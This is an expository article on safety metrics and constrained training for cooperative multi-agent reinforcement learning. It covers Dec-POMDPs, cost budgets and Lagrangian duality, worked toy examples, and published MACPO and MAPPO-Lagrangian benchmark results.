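# Safety metrics for multi-agent systems beyond team return

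## How a good team score can hide harm

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent can be anything that observes and acts, such as a warehouse robot, a drone or a video game character. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action based on what it has observed. After each round of actions, the environment produces a reward, a number designed to be high when things go well. An episode is one run from start to end, and its return is the sum of its rewards. For agents that work as a team, researchers usually add up the whole group's rewards to get the team return, the figure they most often use to compare methods of training a team.

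Two teams can earn the same total reward even if one of them causes collisions, gives nearly all the reward to a single member, or harms people nearby to succeed. The text *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against comparing multi-agent methods by final return alone, because methods with similar returns can differ greatly in safety, fairness and robustness. One of its examples is a drone network in which a method increases return by draining the drones' batteries, which the network's operators would not consider an improvement.

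### The problem a team has to solve

The standard model of a cooperative team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). In a Markov decision process, the state changes step by step, and what happens next depends only on the current state and the action taken. "Partially observable" means no agent sees the whole state. "Decentralised" means each agent chooses its own action based only on what it has seen itself.

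Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, writes the model as a tuple, ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩, whose parts are:

- I, the set of agents, and S, the set of states the world can be in, with a distribution over starting states;
- Aᵢ, the actions open to agent i;
- T, the probability of moving from one state to another when the agents take a given combination of actions;
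- R, the reward for a state and a combination of actions, a single number for the whole team;
- Oᵢ, the things agent i can observe, and O, the probability of each combination of observations;
- H, the number of steps in an episode, and γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

At every step all the agents act at once, the state changes, each agent receives its own observation and the team receives one reward. Since a single observation may say little about the state, an agent does best to remember its history of actions and observations and to choose on the basis of that. The policies of all the agents together form the joint policy, written π. Its score is the expected team return,

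J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where sₜ is the state at step t and aₜ the combination of actions. "Expected" means averaged over everything left to chance, so J is an average over episodes even when people speak of it as *the* return of a policy.

Finding the best joint policy is very hard. If two agents each have two actions and two possible observations, then over three steps each agent can face 7 different histories. That gives each agent 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies and the pair 16,384 joint ones. Over five steps, the pair has about 4.6 billion billion. So outside very small problems, researchers do not compute the best team. They train one, run it for some number of episodes and report its score, so the choice of score matters a great deal.

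### Why the total became the score

Team return seems a natural metric to report for a Dec-POMDP, partly because the model assumes that all the agents share a single reward. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, classes the Dec-POMDP as the common-payoff case of the partially observable stochastic game, a wider model in which each player may have its own payoff. The idea of a group with one payoff and scattered information is decades older than the Dec-POMDP. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, trace it to team theory, which economists developed from the 1950s, and to work on decentralised control in engineering.

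Researchers also use team return for practical reasons. Learning algorithms maximise it, and every environment produces it, whereas a win rate exists only in environments that can be won. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* that researchers can apply statistical methods from single-agent studies, because a shared reward gives them only one return value to track. Under their protocol, researchers always report returns, along with any metric specific to the environment, such as the win rate.

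"Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL" gives good reasons for wanting a protocol. It reviews 75 papers on cooperative learning from 2016 to 2022 and finds that a third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. It also re-examines published results on 14 maps of a StarCraft benchmark, where a method called QMIX had beaten a simpler one called VDN, and shows that the difference disappears on a selection of 6 of those maps. The paper recommends more training runs, fixed sets of tasks and confidence intervals, which make the score a more trustworthy measure of team performance. But because its protocol is built around return and win rate, it doesn't settle whether team performance is all that one should measure.

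*Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) calls two policies outcome-similar when their scores differ by no more than a small tolerance, and compares how they behave. In its main testbed, agents choose among tasks scattered over a map. If several pick the same task, the nearest agent keeps it and the others lose a turn. Across a range of learning methods, the researchers found policies with nearly identical return that differed substantially in how the agents coordinated. A clash in this testbed only wastes time, so the experiment is not evidence about harm. It does show that return can fail to distinguish different behaviours, even in a simple environment designed to make behaviour easy to see.

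### Training together, acting apart

Most methods in the field follow a scheme called centralised training with decentralised execution. Amato traces it to planning research from 2002, in which a planner worked out the policies centrally and the agents then carried them out separately. In the scheme's present form, the algorithm may use information during training that no single agent will have later, such as the true state of the world, the other agents' policies, or an estimate of how well the whole team is doing. Once training ends, each agent acts only on its own history. Amato knows of no formal definition of the scheme, and he counts any use of centralised information during learning as an instance of it.

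A common method trains a critic, a neural network that estimates the team's future return from all the agents' information. The algorithm uses those estimates to adjust each agent's policy, and the agents do not need the critic after deployment.

A simulator can help measure harm because it can record events that the agents never observe. If one robot forces another off its path, the training algorithm and the researcher evaluating the team can both receive that information, even if neither robot saw it happen. After deployment, each robot has to avoid collisions using only its own sensors.

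Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) trains a team with proximal policy optimisation, a method that limits how far each update can move a policy. Its value function can use global information during training, and it maximises only the shared reward. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) tested MAPPO on four benchmarks. It matched or beat more specialised methods in most of those tests, so it has become a common baseline for teams trained on reward alone.

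### Two teams that both score 30

Suppose three robots deliver parcels in a shopping street, and each earns reward for the parcels it delivers. They must stay out of a marked pedestrian lane. A shopkeeper who has nothing to do with the deliveries needs her loading door kept clear. Training produces two joint policies. Under policy A, the robots split the street and keep to the roadway. Under policy B, one robot cuts through the pedestrian lane and takes most of the parcels, while the other two queue in front of the loading door. The figures are invented averages per episode, with the shopkeeper's loss in the same units as reward.

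| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Team return | 30 | 30 |
| Return of each robot | 10, 10, 10 | 25, 5, 0 |
| Episodes in which a robot breaks the rule | 1 in 100 | 20 in 100 |
| Return of the worst-off robot | 10 | 0 |
| Largest share that one robot takes | 33% | 83% |
| Cost to the shopkeeper | 0 | 8 |

By team return the two are tied, and an algorithm such as MAPPO, given that total as its reward, has no ground for choosing A. If B delivered one more parcel it would rank first. The rest of the table answers four questions that the total leaves out:

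- Did the team break a rule?
- How did the worst-off agent fare?
- How unequal were the returns?
- Who outside the team did it harm?

B does worse on all four, which makes the example easy to judge but a little misleading, because one answer can be worse without the others being worse. A robot that crosses an empty pedestrian lane breaks the rule but hurts nobody. If the robots stay out of the lane but block the door, the shopkeeper still loses 8, even though they have broken no rule because none covers doors.

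The middle two questions are the easiest to confuse, but a measure of inequality such as the Gini coefficient cannot replace the lowest return, or vice versa. Returns of 15, 15 and 0 are less unequal than policy B's 25, 5 and 0, but the worst-off robot still gets 0. Returns of 2, 2 and 2 are perfectly equal, but every robot gets less than the worst-off robot in a team with returns of 14, 11 and 5.

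The four answers can't replace the team return either, because three robots that never leave the depot break no rules, earn equal amounts and block no doors. Cardei and colleagues similarly warn that a low rate of interference in their own diagnostics may mean that agents coordinate well or that they are hardly doing anything.

Some of these figures are harder to obtain than the total. A strict Dec-POMDP has only a shared reward and no individual returns, so the second and third questions make sense only where the environment also records what each agent received. Some environments do compute individual rewards, but the separate values are lost when they are added together. In the football tasks that Yu and colleagues used, for example, the shared reward is the sum of the players' individual rewards. The shopkeeper's loss is even harder to obtain, because it isn't recorded unless somebody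 includes her in the simulation.

Rare violations are also easy to miss, because a test with enough episodes to estimate average return can have far too few to support a safety claim. Gorsane and colleagues' protocol defaults to 32 test episodes at each check during training. If episodes are independent, policy A, which breaks the rule once in a hundred episodes, has a 72% chance of completing all 32 without a violation. The protocol's larger final test, of 320 episodes, cuts that chance to about 4%. But a policy that breaks the rule once in a thousand episodes would still complete the larger test without a violation 73% of the time.

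Amato notes that "safe" in this field usually refers to constraints, such as not colliding or not entering a forbidden area, and that discussions of AI safety use the word more broadly, to include concerns about agents that cooperate in ways harmful to others. Only the first of the four questions clearly fits the narrow sense. The shopkeeper's question belongs to the broader one, and even full compliance with the lane rule would not answer it.

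### Measuring harm and training against it

A researcher who has counted the violations under policy B can report the count next to the return, which leaves the robots' behavior unchanged, or feed it to the learning algorithm, which changes the policy. Papers that study one use are not evidence about the other.

Cardei and colleagues compute their diagnostics from recordings of finished policies and do not use them in training. In a separate experiment, they added a penalty for clashes to the reward, and the agents' coordination changed with little change in task return. This suggests that a team can sometimes improve on a neglected measure without losing much of its score. It is uncertain how far this applies to real harms, because reducing clashes tends to help with the task, whereas a robot that avoids a short cut may deliver less.

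The usual training signal for safety is a cost, a number that the environment emits separately from reward when something unwanted happens. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes how training can include the cost through a penalised reward, r − λc, where r is the reward, c the cost and λ a weight. The choice of weight can determine which policy scores higher. Suppose policy B delivers one more parcel than A, so that it returns 31 to A's 30, and each episode with a violation incurs a fixed penalty. B breaks the rule 19 percentage points more often than A, so A scores higher only if the penalty exceeds 1/0.19, or about 5.3. A penalty of 5 would still favour B, which breaks the rule in one episode out of five. The main alternative is to set a budget for the cost and have the algorithm find the weight.

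In either case, the learner responds only to costs that someone has defined. A penalty for entering the pedestrian lane might well keep policy B out of it, and the violation rate would then fall towards zero in both training and the published results. But the two idle robots could still stand in front of the loading door, because the penalty doesn't cover that.

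## The constrained Dec-POMDP: maximising team reward under a cost budget

An engineer who wants delivery robots to stay out of a pedestrian lane may not know how many parcels one entry into the lane is worth, so she has to guess at the size of a penalty. She is more likely to know how many entries the city will tolerate. In a constrained Dec-POMDP she can use that limit directly. The model keeps every part of the Dec-POMDP and adds K cost functions, c₁ to c_K, each with its own budget, b₁ to b_K. Each cost, like the reward, depends on the state and on the agents' combined actions. The expected cost of a joint policy is

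Jₖ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ cₖ(sₜ, aₜ) ],

and the problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to Jₖ(π) ≤ bₖ for k = 1, …, K.

In *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents*, Khan and Subramanian (2023) study this problem with robot teams, fleets of automated cars and city traffic lights in mind. They minimise a loss instead of maximising a reward as above, which changes only the signs.

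With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a collision at step 100 adds only 0.37 to the discounted cost, so a budget on discounted cost does not limit the number of collisions. The examples below use an undiscounted cost to limit that number, which works as long as episodes end after a finite number of steps.

### What a budget can limit

Under per-agent constraints, each agent i has its own cost and budget. A shared constraint limits a single cost that depends on what all the agents do. In the parcel example, policy B breaks the lane rule in 20 of 100 episodes, and the same robot is responsible each time. A shared budget of 0.21 violations per episode would allow policy B, while three separate budgets of 0.07 would rule it out, even though they add up to the same total. Separate budgets can also fail, because they can miss a hazard that the robots create together. If a footbridge can carry only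 two robots and three cross at once, each robot may still be well within a limit on its own weight.

Constraints also differ in how strictly they apply. In this table, c is the number of robots that enter the lane at a given step.

| Constraint | Requirement | What it means for the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | E[Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ b | At most b entries per episode on average |
| Chance | P(Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ) > b) ≤ δ | More than b entries in at most a share δ of episodes |
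| Hard total | Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ b in every episode | Never more than b entries in an episode |
| Peak, or state-wise | c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ b at every step of every episode | Never more than b robots entering at once |

*Constrained Multiagent Markov Decision Processes* (de Nijs, Walraven and colleagues, 2021) draws similar distinctions in its taxonomy. A constraint is soft if it only has to hold in expectation, and hard if it has to hold however events turn out. Which one is appropriate depends on what happens when the team exceeds the limit. A few minutes of excess current may heat a power cable without damaging it, so a soft limit can be enough. If the overload would cause a blackout, the limit should be hard. But hard limits can make plans extremely cautious, because the planner has to prepare for cases such as several machines breaking down at once.

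An expected-cost constraint only loosely limits the cost of any single episode. A budget of 0.5 entries allows one entry in every second episode, but also 50 entries in one episode out of a hundred. The constraint does give some protection against frequent violations. If costs cannot be negative and the budget is b, Markov's inequality implies that the probability of a total cost of a or more is at most b/a. With a budget of 0.01 entries, at most 1% of episodes can therefore contain an entry.

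We can also turn a chance constraint into a constraint on expected cost by adding a cost of 1 at the end of every episode that broke the rule. Kalagarla, Kartik and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Control of Logically Constrained Partially Observable and Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes*, do this for rules about the order of events, such as "whenever the battery is low, eventually reach a charging station". They translate the rule into a small automaton that tracks the episode and ends in an accepting state only if the agents obeyed. Including the automaton's state in the environment's state turns a minimum probability of obeying into an ordinary constraint on an expectation. Peak constraints are much stricter, and some methods for drone teams aim to meet them with no violations.

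Many papers on safe multi-agent learning start from a constrained Markov game instead of a constrained Dec-POMDP. Its agents usually see the whole state, and each may have its own reward. If the rewards differ, there is no single quantity to maximise, so researchers look for an equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent can gain by changing its own behaviour while staying within its budgets. With one shared reward, the two models differ mainly in how much each agent can see. The MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian algorithms address this shared-reward case, training teams with a budget for every agent.

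### Turning the budget into a price

The standard approach puts a price on each cost. Constraint k gets a weight λₖ ≥ 0, its Lagrange multiplier, and the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − Σₖ λₖ (Jₖ(π) − bₖ).

Take a fixed policy π and choose the multipliers that make L as small as possible. If π stays within every budget, none of the brackets is positive, so the best choice is λ = 0 and L equals the team's return. If π exceeds a budget, a larger multiplier on that constraint pushes L down without limit. The constrained problem is therefore the same as

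max over π of [ min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ) ].

The dual problem reverses the order and takes the minimum over λ of the maximum over π. This is convenient because, for a fixed λ, the maximisation is an ordinary Dec-POMDP with reward R − Σₖ λₖcₖ, plus a constant that no policy can affect. A researcher can hand it to MAPPO or any other method that maximises a team reward. The multiplier then needs only a simple correction. L changes with λₖ at the rate −(Jₖ(π) − bₖ), so the algorithm measures the cost of the current policy and sets

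λₖ ← max(0, λₖ + η (Jₖ(π) − bₖ)),

where η is a small step size. The price rises while the team is over budget and falls while it is under. In a longer paper, Khan and Subramanian (2023), *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs*, move the multiplier more slowly than the policies, so that the policies have almost settled each time the price changes.

The dual value can't be lower than the best return within budget. If π meets its budgets, L(π, λ) is at least J(π) for every λ, so the maximum of L over policies is also at least J(π). Strong duality holds when the two values are equal. Otherwise, their difference is the duality gap, and no multiplier λ makes the penalised problem equivalent to the constrained one.

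### Go or Wait

A very small problem can produce a gap. Two agents each choose Go or Wait, once, without communicating. The team earns 10 if both go and nothing otherwise. The cost is 1 if at least one agent goes, and the budget limits the average cost to 0.5. For example, the agents could be two robots that have to lift a crate together in an aisle that people must leave as soon as either robot enters.

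Without randomness the agents can only wait, since even one agent going costs 1. If they both see the same coin flip, they can go on heads and wait on tails, which on average earns 5 and costs 0.5. No policy within budget does better, because the team earns its 10 only in episodes where at least one agent goes, and the budget allows that in at most half of them.

Now suppose each agent has to flip its own coin. If they go with probabilities p and q, then

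return = 10pq and cost = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).

The best the agents can do within budget is p = q = 1 − √0.5, or about 0.29, which earns about 0.86. At least one agent still goes in half of all episodes, but both go in only about 9%. In 41% of episodes exactly one agent goes, so the team incurs the full cost but earns no reward.

The dual value is 5 with either a shared coin or private coins. For a given λ, the Lagrangian L is 10 − λ/2 if both agents go, λ/2 if both wait, and −λ/2 if only one goes. No random mixture can exceed the largest of these. With private coins, this is because L is linear in p when q is fixed and in q when p is fixed, so some deterministic pair of choices attains the maximum. The larger of 10 − λ/2 and λ/2 is smallest at λ = 10, where both equal 5. The duality gap is therefore zero with a shared coin and about 5 − 0.86 = 4.14 with private coins.

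This example has a single, fully visible state, so partial observability does not cause the gap. The gap would also appear in a constrained Markov game whose agents randomise separately.

### The coin that strong duality needs

The two 2023 papers by Khan and Subramanian contain a theorem that appears to rule this gap out. They claim strong duality for cooperative constrained POMDPs under the following assumptions:

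- the horizon is infinite, with a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1;
- each agent has finitely many actions, and the possible observations are countable;
- the loss has a lower bound (equivalently, the reward has an upper bound), and the constraint costs have both a lower and an upper bound;
- each agent randomises on its own, given its private history and whatever all the agents have observed in common.

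They also claim that an optimal multiplier exists under one more assumption, Slater's condition, which requires that some joint policy keep every cost strictly below its budget.

Go or Wait satisfies all of this. It has an infinite horizon if, after their one choice, the agents move to a state with no reward and no cost and stay there. If both agents wait, 0.5 of the budget is left unused, so Slater's condition also holds. By the theorem, the best return with private coins should equal the dual value, but the best return is 0.86 and the dual value is 5, so the theorem is false as stated.

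The mistake is in a step that relies on convexity. To swap the maximum and the minimum, Khan and Subramanian use a minimax theorem that requires a convex set of policies, meaning a set that contains every mixture of any two of its members. They apply it to joint policies in which each agent draws its own policy from a private lottery. An even mixture of "both go" and "both wait" isn't in that set, because the agents would have to randomise and still always match, which private lotteries can't ensure. Mixing each agent's lottery separately stays inside the set, but the resulting return isn't the average that the proof requires. Each agent would go with probability 0.5, and the team would earn 2.5 at a cost of 0.75, whereas the two original policies average a return of 5 at a cost of 0.5.

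Khan and Subramanian take a different position in a later paper, *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies* (2025), where they write that strong duality in general requires joint randomisation across the team. They also compare ways for a team to randomise. If the agents randomise independently, it makes no difference whether each one draws a complete policy at the start or randomises again at every step. If they randomise jointly, it is enough to draw from deterministic joint policies. In each comparison, both methods can produce the same probabilities over histories and actions, and hence the same returns and costs.

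In a finite problem, a joint draw closes the duality gap because finding the best draw is a linear programme, and a linear programme with an optimal solution has no duality gap. There are finitely many deterministic joint policies, each with a return and K costs. A shared lottery assigns each policy a probability, so the team's return and costs are averages of the policies' returns and costs, weighted by those probabilities. Some best lottery uses at most K + 1 policies. Go or Wait has one constraint, and its best lottery uses two policies.

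Agents can share a source of randomness without exchanging messages during the task. An engineer can load the same list of random numbers into every robot before they set out, or the robots can all respond to a public signal. In methods such as MAPPO, however, each agent normally samples its own action independently, so the 2023 theorem's guarantee doesn't cover a team trained this way with a Lagrange multiplier.

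### Would a penalty be enough?

The dual problem already trains the team on a penalised reward, which raises the question of whether choosing a fixed λ and training once could replace the budget. The table ranks the joint policies in Go or Wait by their penalised score, return − λ × cost.

| Joint policy | Return | Cost | Score at λ = 8 | Score at λ = 10 | Score at λ = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
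| Both go | 10 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Both wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared coin | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Private coins, p ≈ 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.5 | −3.14 | −4.14 | −5.14 |

Below a penalty of 10, the best policy is for both agents to go, which incurs twice the permitted cost. Above 10, the best policy is for both to wait, which earns nothing. At exactly 10, going, waiting and every shared lottery between them are tied, so maximising the penalised reward does not single out the lottery that uses exactly the budget. The best policy with private coins is not optimal at any penalty. More generally, Khan and Subramanian note that even someone who knows the optimal multiplier may end up with a policy that breaks the constraint. They expect this to matter less during learning, because the multiplier keeps adjusting to violations.

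Go or Wait suggests that this depends on which policy the researcher keeps. Suppose λ starts at 0, the step size is 0.3, and the team finds the best policy after every update. While both agents go, λ rises by 0.15 each time, and it passes 10 at the 67th update. From then on, λ alternates between 10.05 and 9.9, and the team alternates between waiting and going. Averaged over many later updates, the return is close to 5 and the cost is close to 0.5. But the final policy is either "both wait" or "both go". To meet the budget without giving up the return, the researcher has to save both policies and have the team flip a shared coin to choose between them.

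Defenders of penalties can reasonably reply that the harm to people in the aisle doesn't depend on the budget. If each interruption does harm worth 8 units of reward, the robots should go every time, and if it does harm worth 12, they should never go. The coin-flipping team is ideal only if interruptions are harmless up to an average of 0.5 and intolerable just above it, which is a strange assumption for the budget to make. Defenders can add that a penalty works well for a rule the agents must never break, since any penalty above 10 keeps both of them waiting. Larger problems may also have many policies between the two extremes, so that a well-chosen penalty brings the team close to its budget.

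This reply is convincing when somebody can say how much reward the harm is worth and when every violation does the same amount of harm. Often neither is true. A permit may limit the average noise level, in which case the average is itself the requirement. A penalty's effect also depends on the rest of the reward. A penalty of 12 keeps both agents waiting, but if the reward for lifting the crate doubled to 20, both would go. The budget of 0.5 would not need to change, although its multiplier would rise to 20.

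So a penalty can't always replace a budget, but the example isn't a reason to prefer budgets everywhere. Most constrained learning methods use a penalty to meet a budget, and you can't tell from the penalised return alone whether they met it. At λ = 8, for example, "both go" has the highest score in the table but is well over budget.

### Finding a policy within budget

As Sinha and colleagues note, solving a Dec-POMDP optimally is NEXP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a nondeterministic computer can solve in exponential time, and even approximate solutions are hard to find. Adding constraints can't make the general problem easier, because with a high enough budget the constrained problem is the same as the original Dec-POMDP. With constraints, a search through only deterministic policies may also miss the best solution, as it does in Go or Wait.

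Practical algorithms often stop at a local optimum. One common approach improves one agent at a time while holding the others fixed, and stops when no agent can raise the score alone. Sinha and colleagues show how this can fail in a game where two agents earn 2 if both take the first action, 6 if both take the second, and −10 if they differ. If both start out choosing the first action 90% of the time, each does best by sticking with it, and the team ends up with 2. They address this by giving extra weight to unlikely high rewards early in training. They developed the method to improve return, without cost constraints.

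A shared cost can create a worse trap. Suppose both agents in Go or Wait currently go, and the penalty is 100. The team scores 10 − 100 = −90. If one agent switches to Wait, the other still causes the cost and the team loses the reward, so the score drops to −100. Neither agent has a reason to stop alone, however high the penalty gets. Agents can also get stuck waiting when the penalty is low. With a penalty of 1, both going would score 9, but an agent that goes while its partner waits scores −1. Randomness during training can help agents stop going. If each agent still waits a tenth of the time, a penalty above 90 makes waiting the better choice, though that is nine times the optimal multiplier. A rising multiplier with continued violations therefore doesn't show that the budget is impossible to meet.

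Kalagarla and colleagues instead solve a sequence of unconstrained problems, adjust the multiplier between them, and bound how far the resulting policy is from optimal. To handle several agents, they imagine a coordinator who sees only the information that all the agents share. The coordinator gives each agent a rule for turning its private observations into actions, which reduces the team's problem to a single-agent one. The guarantee is useful, but the coordinator has an enormous number of rules to choose from, and every round still requires solving a hard problem.

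Much of the earlier planning research avoided this difficulty by studying agents that affect one another only through a limited resource. In *Optimal Resource Allocation and Policy Formulation in Loosely-Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, Dolgov and Durfee solved for who gets which resources and how each agent should act in one optimisation problem that maximised the group's welfare. The survey by de Nijs and colleagues covers many later methods of this type, for problems such as charging electric cars from one neighbourhood grid or maintaining many machines on one budget.

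Soft constraints are fairly easy to handle when the agents are otherwise independent and each one sees its own state. The planner can write a linear programme whose variables are the probabilities that agent i is in state s at time t and takes action a. The total reward and the total resource use are both linear in these variables, so the planner can find the optimum in polynomial time. Alternatively, the planner can set a penalty per unit of the resource, let each agent compute its best policy under that penalty, and use a smaller linear programme to choose a mixture of the policies found so far. This programme also produces a new penalty, and the process repeats until the penalty stops changing. The penalty is again a Lagrange multiplier, but here the planner chooses the mixture explicitly.

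Private coins are enough in these problems because the sums depend only on each agent's own probabilities. Suppose the rules of Go or Wait changed so that each agent that goes adds 5 to the team's reward and 0.5 to its cost, whatever the other does. If each agent used its own coin to go with probability 0.5, the team would average a reward of 5 and a cost of 0.5, with no gap. The original game has a gap because its reward and cost depend on what the agents do together.

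The average would still hide some high-cost episodes. With private coins, in a quarter of all episodes both agents in the modified game go and incur a cost of 1. A hard limit of 0.5 would rule that out. The planner could meet it by allotting the whole budget to one agent in advance, and the team would still earn 5. Allotting resources in advance is usually less efficient, however, because one agent may not need its share when another does.

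Agents that can communicate during the task can correct such allotments along the way. De Nijs and Stuckey (2020), in *Risk-Aware Conditional Replanning for Globally Constrained Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, start from a fast planning method that is unsafe on its own and replan only when the risk of breaking a shared constraint gets too high. They report that this can take less computation and earn more reward than replanning without regard to risk, while still respecting the constraint. Robots that lose radio contact can't replan together and have to rely on what they agreed before setting out.

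## Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo: a cost budget for each agent

A budget defines which joint policies are acceptable, but a team of neural networks still has to learn an acceptable one by trial and error. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, proposed two algorithms for this, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, and built a set of simulated robots to test them on. Researchers were still using both as baselines in October 2026.

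### One robot, several agents

MuJoCo is a physics simulator for studying robot control. In its multi-agent version, several agents each control some of the joints of a single robot. In the 2×4 Ant task, two agents each control four joints of a four-legged robot, while 4×2 Ant has four agents with two joints each. All the agents receive the same reward, mainly for moving the robot forward.

Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo adds obstacles and costs. The Ant walks down a corridor whose walls bend at an angle, and incurs a cost of 1 at each step in which its torso is less than 1.8 metres from a wall or it has toppled over. The HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, moves through a corridor containing moving bombs and incurs a cost of 1 whenever it comes within 9 metres of one. Episodes last 1,000 steps, with tight budgets of 0.2 for the Ant and 5 for the HalfCheetah. Gu and colleagues also built Safe Multi-Agent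 Robosuite, in which agents jointly control robot arms that lift a block or push a peg into a hole while avoiding marked areas.

Gu and colleagues model these tasks as a constrained Markov game in which each agent i has its own costs and budgets. An agent's cost at each step, Cᵢ(s, aᵢ), depends only on the state and its own action, so other agents can raise it only later, by changing the state. They consider this realistic, arguing that when a car runs a red light, other cars may not be at immediate risk of hitting pedestrians, but the resulting traffic can cause hazards soon afterwards.

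A cost restricted in this way can still cover problems like Go or Wait, where the cost depends on what both agents choose at the same moment, if the environment records their choices in the next state and assigns the cost there. The robot tasks work in roughly this way, since their costs depend on where the torso is after every agent has acted.

A bigger limitation is that all the agents share the robot's torso. The published cost formulas don't distinguish between agents, so each agent has its own budget but they all incur the same cost. The benchmark therefore can't show how an algorithm performs when keeping one agent safe makes another less safe. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) makes the sharing explicit by using a single cost that depends on the joint action and for which all the agents are responsible.

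### How MACPO updates a team

If several agents change their policies at once, each assuming that the others will stay the same, the changes can conflict. MACPO updates the agents one at a time, in random order, so that each update can account for the earlier ones.

To do this, it has to divide the credit for a joint action. The advantage of an action is how much better than average the team can expect to do after taking it. For two agents,

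A(s, a₁, a₂) = A₁(s, a₁) + A₂(s, a₁, a₂).

The first term is the gain from agent 1's action while agent 2 behaves as usual. The second is the further gain from agent 2's action, given what agent 1 does. Suppose each agent in Go or Wait goes half the time, so the team earns 2.5 on average. If agent 1 goes, the average rises to 5, an advantage of 2.5. If agent 2 then also goes, the team earns 10, which adds another 5. The sum, 7.5, is the difference between 10 and the original average. If each agent in turn raises its own term, the total must rise too.

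Each round of training has the following steps:

1. The team runs its current joint policy for some episodes. Critics use the data to estimate advantages, both for the shared reward and for each agent's cost.
2. Each agent in turn looks for the policy with the highest expected advantage, given the new policies of the agents before it.
3. The agent's current expected cost plus a predicted change must not exceed its budget. The prediction, called the cost surrogate, is the new policy's average cost advantage in the states that the old joint policy visited.
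4. The new policy must also stay in a trust region, a small neighbourhood around the old one. A very different policy could take the robot to states it has rarely visited, where the surrogate would be unreliable. MACPO measures the distance by KL divergence, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and grows as they diverge.
5. Solving this problem exactly is impractical for a neural network. MACPO treats reward and cost as linear in the network's parameters and KL divergence as quadratic, solves the simpler problem, and shortens the step until the sampled data show an improvement within the limits.
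6. If the result is still over budget, a recovery step ignores the reward and changes the parameters only to reduce the cost, again within the trust region.

MAPPO-Lagrangian also updates the agents in turn, but it replaces the cost limit with a penalty. Each agent maximises its reward advantage minus λ times its cost advantage, where λ is the agent's own Lagrange multiplier. Instead of a trust region, it uses the clipping from PPO, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a fixed ratio. Clipping avoids second-derivative calculations, which take a lot of computation for large networks. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), MAPPO-Lagrangian takes less computing time than MACPO on most of the challenging tasks.

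Gu and colleagues call MACPO's constraint hard and MAPPO-Lagrangian's soft. In de Nijs and colleagues' terms, both are soft because they limit only expected cost. But MACPO rejects an update if the agent's predicted cost is over budget, whereas MAPPO-Lagrangian only penalizes such an update and can still make it while λ is too low.

### The results from 2021

Gu and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds. They included three methods that ignore cost for comparison: MAPPO, IPPO (in which each agent runs PPO independently) and HAPPO (which updates agents in sequence, as MACPO does).

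The constrained methods began with unsafe policies, but their costs soon fell to about zero and stayed there. The other three methods went far over budget. MACPO's cost fell steadily, while MAPPO-Lagrangian's was less well controlled early on. Gu and colleagues attribute this to MAPPO-Lagrangian taking only five gradient steps per update, sometimes too few to solve the constrained problem.

MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward than MACPO, and on the Ant tasks it even beat unconstrained MAPPO. Neither constrained method beat HAPPO on any task. This doesn't count against them, since HAPPO had no safety constraints, but anyone choosing a method by team return would have picked HAPPO, which repeatedly entered the danger zones.

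It is harder to tell how much the safety constraints reduced reward. On the HalfCheetah tasks, costs fell to about zero even though the budget was 5. Either the robot could avoid the bombs without losing reward, or the algorithms were more cautious than necessary.

### How the two methods have fared since

In later comparisons, MAPPO-Lagrangian has kept to its budgets better than MACPO. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the obstacles with speed limits, so reward and cost conflict directly, because a robot earns reward by moving fast. MACPO exceeded the cost limit on four of the seven multi-agent tasks in the paper's main table, by between 3% and 30%. MAPPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit on all seven, but earned only 28% to 60% as much reward as unconstrained MAPPO. HAPPO again earned the most reward on every task, but incurred 17 to 39 times the permitted cost.

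In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) tested both algorithms on three of these tasks with much tighter limits. The table shows the averages over three runs of 10 million steps.

| Task | Cost limit | MACPO: reward | MACPO: cost | MAPPO-Lagrangian: reward | MAPPO-Lagrangian: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×4 Ant | 0.2 | 859 | 1.21 | 1,549 | 0.13 |
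| 4×2 Ant | 1 | 1,098 | 3.36 | 1,723 | 0.43 |
| 2×3 HalfCheetah | 5 | 1,317 | 5.00 | 1,138 | 0.10 |

MACPO met all three limits after 1 million steps, when its reward was only between 181 and 315. Shmueli and Shperberg explain that both algorithms have near-zero costs early in training because the robots barely move and so stay under the speed limit.

They also adapted the two algorithms to StarCraft battles, with a cost for each unit the team loses. When the limit was zero casualties, MAPPO-Lagrangian met it on one of 12 maps within 5 million steps, and MACPO met it on none.

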